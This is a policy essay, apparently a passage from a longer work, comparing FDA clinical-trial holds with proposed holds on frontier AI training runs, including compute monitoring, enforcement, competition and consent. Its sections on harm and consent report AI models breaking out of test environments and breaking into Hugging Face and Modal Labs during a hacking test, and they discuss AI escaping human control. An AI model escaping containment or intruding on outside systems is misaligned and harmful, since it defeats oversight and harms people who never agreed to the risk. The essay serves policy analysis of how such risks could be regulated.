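
Drug developers are easy to identify because trials are expensive, patents require a named owner and the FDA deals with a single sponsor even when another company discovered the drug. Regulation has also made these firms easier to observe, since they have departments that keep records and answer the agency's questions.

The leading AI developers are also well known, and the rising cost of frontier training may keep their number small. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that more efficient training and cheap modifications could bring many smaller organisations into the field. A company that builds a product on another developer's model may also change the model's safeguards without the information needed to test the result.

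The law could require one organisation to take responsibility for each large training run, as a sponsor does for a drug trial. That would work for a company training in a known data centre. It would do little about an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, because thousands of people could modify it and no regulator could recall every copy. A hold is therefore far more useful before a developer publishes the weights than afterwards.

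### Harms without a track record

Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have long had ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it leads to a transplant or death. Trials can also be large enough for ordinary statistics to apply.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. In the first, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, people can list the possible harms but cannot give them probabilities. In the second, they cannot complete the list, and regulators who rely on past experience may assume that nothing worse than the worst known case can happen. Testers can make the same mistake, as supervisors did before the 2008 crisis when their stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

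Medicine also has trouble predicting and explaining harm, though to a lesser degree. Animal studies failed to predict the leukaemias in the French gene therapy trial, and Juno never fully explained the patient deaths in its trial. But doctors could recognise leukaemia and brain swelling and count the patients affected. No such count exists for AI systems escaping human control and causing a catastrophe, so researchers cannot check any test against that outcome.

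The FDA often approves drugs on surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for what patients care about, such as tumour growth in place of survival. A model breaking out of its test environment could serve as a similar warning sign for an AI regulator. Researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but they cannot check how often a breakout leads to a disaster, because no such disaster has happened. A regulator could still count breakouts and require developers to prevent them, but it would have no sound basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe from that count.

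Better tests and studies of what happens inside models would narrow this gap, but neither would supply a history of disasters. Regulators could also overreact to imagined disasters. Carpenter and Ezell caution that a frightening scenario does not by itself justify the most restrictive response, because people would also take other steps to protect themselves. But they admit that learning from experience works badly if the first serious accident is very hard to recover from. Both points favour holds triggered by warning signs, such as a breakout or an unreported test result, rather than by proof of a disaster or an imagined one.

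### Tests that outsiders cannot see

A drug company can hardly run a trial in secret, because it needs hospitals, doctors, patients and ethics boards, and it often consults outside statisticians on the design and analysis. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers, change the test and run it again without telling anyone.

Even in medicine, oversight after approval has gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Banking supervision is closer to what AI would need, because examiners look inside the firm. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, while METR's new arrangement with Anthropic involves six researchers.

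A law could require developers to register important tests before running them and to keep records that they cannot secretly edit. Inspectors could then compare the registered tests with the reported results. It would still probably take years to find enough inspectors who understand the models and do not work for the companies.

### Detecting a run by its computing power

Anyone who wants to sell an unapproved medicine has to get past doctors, pharmacists and insurers. Training a model involves none of them, but a large run needs so many chips and so much electricity that the company supplying the computing power may notice. A regulator could require such companies to report large runs.

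A frontier training run needs a data centre so large that it is hard to hide. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,000 chips working for 90 days.

Smaller runs need fewer chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2.5 model with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. On the same assumption, fewer than 1,900 chips could have done that in 90 days. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Epoch's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If these figures are right, neither model would have reached the Act's threshold, and Kimi K2.5 came close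 to matching GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the computing power.

Monitoring computing power is therefore much better at finding the companies that advance the frontier than at finding those a few months behind. This is still useful, because a hold is most valuable when a model might do something no earlier model could, but it would not stop the spread of dangers that earlier models already posed.

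### Chips that move to another run

Suppose a hold stops a training run that was using 30,000 chips. The AI developer can move those chips to another project the same day. A drug sponsor can likewise spend its money on a different drug, but that drug needs its own animal studies, application and patients. The AI developer could restart almost the same run from scratch, with the same data and code, and call it a new model.

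Whether moving the chips to another run defeats the purpose of a hold depends on why the regulator imposed it. If one set of training tasks taught a model to break rules, the company should be free to use the chips for work without those tasks, because leaving them idle would punish the company without making anyone safer. If the whole data centre is insecure, using the chips for another advanced model there would not fix the problem. The order should therefore cover every run that has the same fault, and the company should have to notify the regulator before it uses the freed chips for another large run.

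A limit on large runs would also allow most research to continue. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. A company could use a hold to improve its methods, then train a better model when the hold ended. This makes a hold less of a burden on the company, but also less effective at slowing progress. A regulator that wanted to slow progress itself would have to restrict much more than the FDA does.

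### Making a hold stick

The FDA has a strong advantage beyond its rules on holds, because a company that ignored a hold would still need the agency's approval to sell the drug and would want approval for its next drugs too. Carpenter and Ezell explain that newer drugs tend to be more profitable than older ones, partly because of patents, so even a successful company has good reason to keep the agency's trust.

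Unlike a drug company, which needs FDA approval to sell a new drug, an AI developer needs no such approval to sell a model in the United States. If it secretly finished a training run that was on hold, it could use the model internally or release it under another name. Without a licensing system, a training hold would need its own penalties, large enough to outweigh the value of the model and backed by inspections. Congress could create the penalties fairly easily, but inspectors would need access to tests and chips that regulators now lack.

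Domestic penalties would not reach a developer training abroad. Carpenter and Ezell say that strict rules could drive development to countries with weaker ones, and that common standards would matter more for AI than for medicines because its harms can spread so widely. But they also give an example of standards rising. European countries once regulated medicines less strictly than the United States, then moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two.

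That is encouraging, though it took decades and depended on control over what patients could buy. A country that can keep an unapproved medicine out of its pharmacies can't easily block a downloadable model, or an attack launched by a model running on another continent.

### People who never agreed to take part

Participants in a drug trial are supposed to agree to the risk, and many may also benefit. Juno's patients, for example, could reasonably accept a dangerous treatment because they were already dying. Healthy volunteers in a Phase 1 trial don't expect a medical benefit, but they can decline to join, and they can leave early.

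People in a drug trial agree to take part and can withdraw. Hugging Face was never asked to take part in OpenAI's hacking test, but the models broke into the company anyway. They also broke into a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that models which researchers cannot keep from going rogue could endanger much of the country's digital infrastructure and essential systems. The people who depend on those systems, many of whom have never used AI, cannot withdraw from the experiment.

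Some medical products also put people other than the patient at risk, because an infection can spread. But infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs, while people testing a new AI model may be looking for a danger nobody has seen.

The FDA is stricter when patients cannot consent, and requires its written authorisation before emergency research on them can begin. Applying the same principle to AI would require developers to get permission before any training that could seriously harm outsiders. A system of holds would let training begin without permission, so it would protect outsiders less than the FDA protects patients who cannot consent.

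Collective consent might be a substitute for individual consent. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, proposes banning superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that people can build and control it safely, and significant public approval for its use (*Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*). Requiring such agreement and approval might suit one momentous decision, but it would be unworkable for each of the many training runs that companies start in a year. A legislature could instead set a limit on the risk to outsiders and leave the regulator to apply it, although people on the losing side of the vote, and everyone abroad, would still not have agreed.

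The lack of consent also changes how a regulator should weigh benefits. When the FDA accepts a dangerous cancer drug, the patients who take the risk are the ones who might recover. Outsiders may also benefit from AI, through advances such as better medicine, but the people harmed by a training accident may not be the ones who benefit. It should therefore be harder for a company to justify a serious risk by its model's possible benefits.

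### What a month's delay means

A drug for a rare disease may have one or two competitors, while a delayed AI developer has several close behind. Suppose the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months. Over *t* months it would grow by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/4. The table applies this formula to some actual holds and pauses.

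| Length of stop | Comparable case | Growth in task length over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 6% |
| 30 days | FDA's deadline for answering a complete response | 19% |
| 39 days | OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | 25% |
| 111 days | Median of the FDA holds lifted within a year | 88% |
| One year | Time after which the FDA may make an application inactive | Eightfold |

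These figures describe how fast the whole field would move during a hold, not how much a held company would lose. They make a 30-day hold look tolerable and a year-long one look like an enormous setback, but the company could keep experimenting and might catch up quickly when the hold ended. A model that can work on tasks eight times as long also does not produce eight times the benefit or the danger. If the hold covered all the leading developers, the trend would slow and the calculation would no longer apply.

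The other figure people often cite is the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Taken literally, this means a 30-day hold on the best closed models would use up a quarter of their lead, and a four-month hold would use up all of it.

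That reading depends on how Epoch measured the gap. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of their resamples. When they instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

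Other evidence suggests that the true gap may be even wider. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that the leading companies do not release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private testers run open models through outside providers, which may make them look worse than they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model was six to seven months behind in hacking ability. However, Interconnects points out that the index gives an incomplete picture because standard tests use simple software set-ups rather than the coding tools that models are trained to use.

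A follower's lag also doesn't show how fast it would move without a leader. Epoch estimates in its newsletter that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with less computing power keep up partly by reproducing the leaders' ideas and training on the answers the leaders' models give. Epoch thinks training on those answers could cut the computing power they need severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If the leaders stopped producing new models, their followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down as they caught up. They could still overtake the leaders if they made a discovery of their own.

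The closest rival to a paused model may be another closed American model rather than an open or foreign one. In Epoch's May figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, differences well within the margin of error. A hold on one of these companies would hurt its shareholders, but it would mainly help the other two, so the United States would not lose out. A year-long hold on all three would be far more likely to end the country's lead.

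### The critics' case

Critics of FDA-style regulation think the delays would kill people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses the example of propranolol, a beta blocker used to treat heart conditions. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays cost thousands of lives a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them when a drug does harm, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of people who die waiting for one.

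The argument about blame also applies to holds, since an official who lifts one too early will be easier to criticise than one who waits. The propranolol example is less relevant, because it concerns approval for sale. A hold on training would leave existing models available, so hospitals would keep their current AI tools. They would get new ones later, though, and the critics are right that this does harm. If a new model would have helped to find a useful drug a month sooner, some patients might die because of the delay. Deadlines limit this harm, and a regulator could also be required to publish an estimate of what each long hold has delayed.

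The essay also says that newer AI models often replace older ones after only 10 to 15 months. If competitors kept to their schedules, a 30-day hold would take up 7 to 10 percent of that time, and a 111-day hold would take up 24 to 37 percent. This is a strong argument against copying the FDA's pace but a much weaker one against holds that end within a few weeks.

Another objection is that regulation favours big companies, which can afford lawyers and survive delays. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt most small developers for now. But a hold would still cause serious trouble for a start-up just above the threshold, because it might have only one important run, while Google could move its staff to another. Inexperience contributed to many of the FDA's holds on cancer drugs, and it would probably lead to holds in AI too. A regulator could help by meeting new developers before a run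 and providing secure places to test models, but it could not remove the advantage of having several projects.

The Cato Institute worries that companies would capture the regulator or that politicians would use it against their enemies, and it thinks this danger is greater for products that generate speech. The essay on FDA-style approval adds that requiring permission for such tools might violate the First Amendment. A hold imposed because a model broke into another company's computers concerns conduct more than speech, so it should be easier to defend in court than a hold based on what a model might write. The Claude Fable 5 suspension suggests that political abuse is a danger even without a formal regulator. Publishing the grounds for a hold and giving companies a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

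Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on important tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those tests did not necessarily measure hacking, and Epoch's October estimate for hacking is close to the lower end of Amodei's range. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that recent open models can do many of the same coding tasks as the leading closed ones.

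American restrictions can speed up the shift to Chinese models. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the government's unpredictable decisions about access to American models were encouraging customers to adopt Chinese ones. A predictable process would presumably do less damage, and a hold on an unfinished model would take nothing away from customers. Even so, some dangers will come from abroad whatever a domestic regulator does. Epoch found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

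A hold could give defenders time to prepare for a new hacking ability, though it could not keep that ability from reaching open models. If the ability reaches open models six months after closed ones, then delaying the closed model by a month may give defenders another month, provided the developers of open models depend on copying it. If they would have developed the ability independently, the hold adds no time and leaves defenders without the best tool for finding flaws. A hold is therefore easiest to justify when it is short and addresses a fault in a particular company's training, since repairing that fault is worthwhile whatever happens abroad.

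### "Pacing the Frontier"

Rivalry makes it hard for companies to slow down even when they all want to. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. The numbers in this version are invented. Higher numbers are better, and Company A's result comes first in each pair.

| | B pauses | B continues |
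|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by continuing, and the same is true for B. They both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing. If a government bans both from continuing and imposes a 2-point penalty on a company it catches, the expected penalty exceeds the one-point gain only if the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. A 10-point penalty would deter them with any chance above 10 percent. Agreements to slow down therefore need a way to detect cheating, though it doesn't have to be perfect if the penalties are high.

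Real companies are not always in this position, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's short pauses showed, but the dilemma is more serious when a pause is long or when outsiders face most of the danger.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed at the launch, and the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported it (The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). A day later the total was 1,224 (thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief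 scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

The AI workers' statement does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Experts told Nolan that government-backed rules could hold every company to the same standard and verify that a slowdown was real.

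The statement is good evidence that senior people at competing companies take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show what most of their colleagues think. According to a count that thezvi quotes, based on LinkedIn's employee numbers, the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. The statement commits nobody to a pause, so people who disagree about whether one will ever be necessary could all sign it.

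Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, criticised the statement for understating the danger. He thinks security measures and oversight would be useless against AI systems that had begun to improve themselves. If he is right, a hold that ends when a company repairs its security would be far too weak for such systems, and governments would need to stop companies from building them. Others object that any groundwork for international control could lead to tyranny. The statement is limited to a request for tools, which avoids both arguments but leaves open who would decide to use them.

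Geoff Penington, a signatory at OpenAI, mentioned one legal obstacle, antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Companies that agreed to delay their products could be accused of forming a cartel, while a company obeying a government order would be much safer legally. A law could also allow companies to share information about safety faults without discussing prices or release dates.

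Dean Ball, another signatory at OpenAI, suggested an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. That would cover most of the leading developers, but each government would have to believe the other was complying. Some experts told Nolan that nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification, could be a model. The size of frontier training runs would help inspectors, as would the challenges to individual chips that Belfield proposed. Training runs at a company like Moonshot would be harder to find, so an agreement would need either a threshold below 10^26 operations or direct access to the companies.

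Governments don't need an international agreement to impose a hold on one developer for a repairable fault. The FDA never asked other countries to stop their trials before it stopped Juno's. Slowing the whole field for many months would require an agreement, because developers in other countries would have to stop as well.
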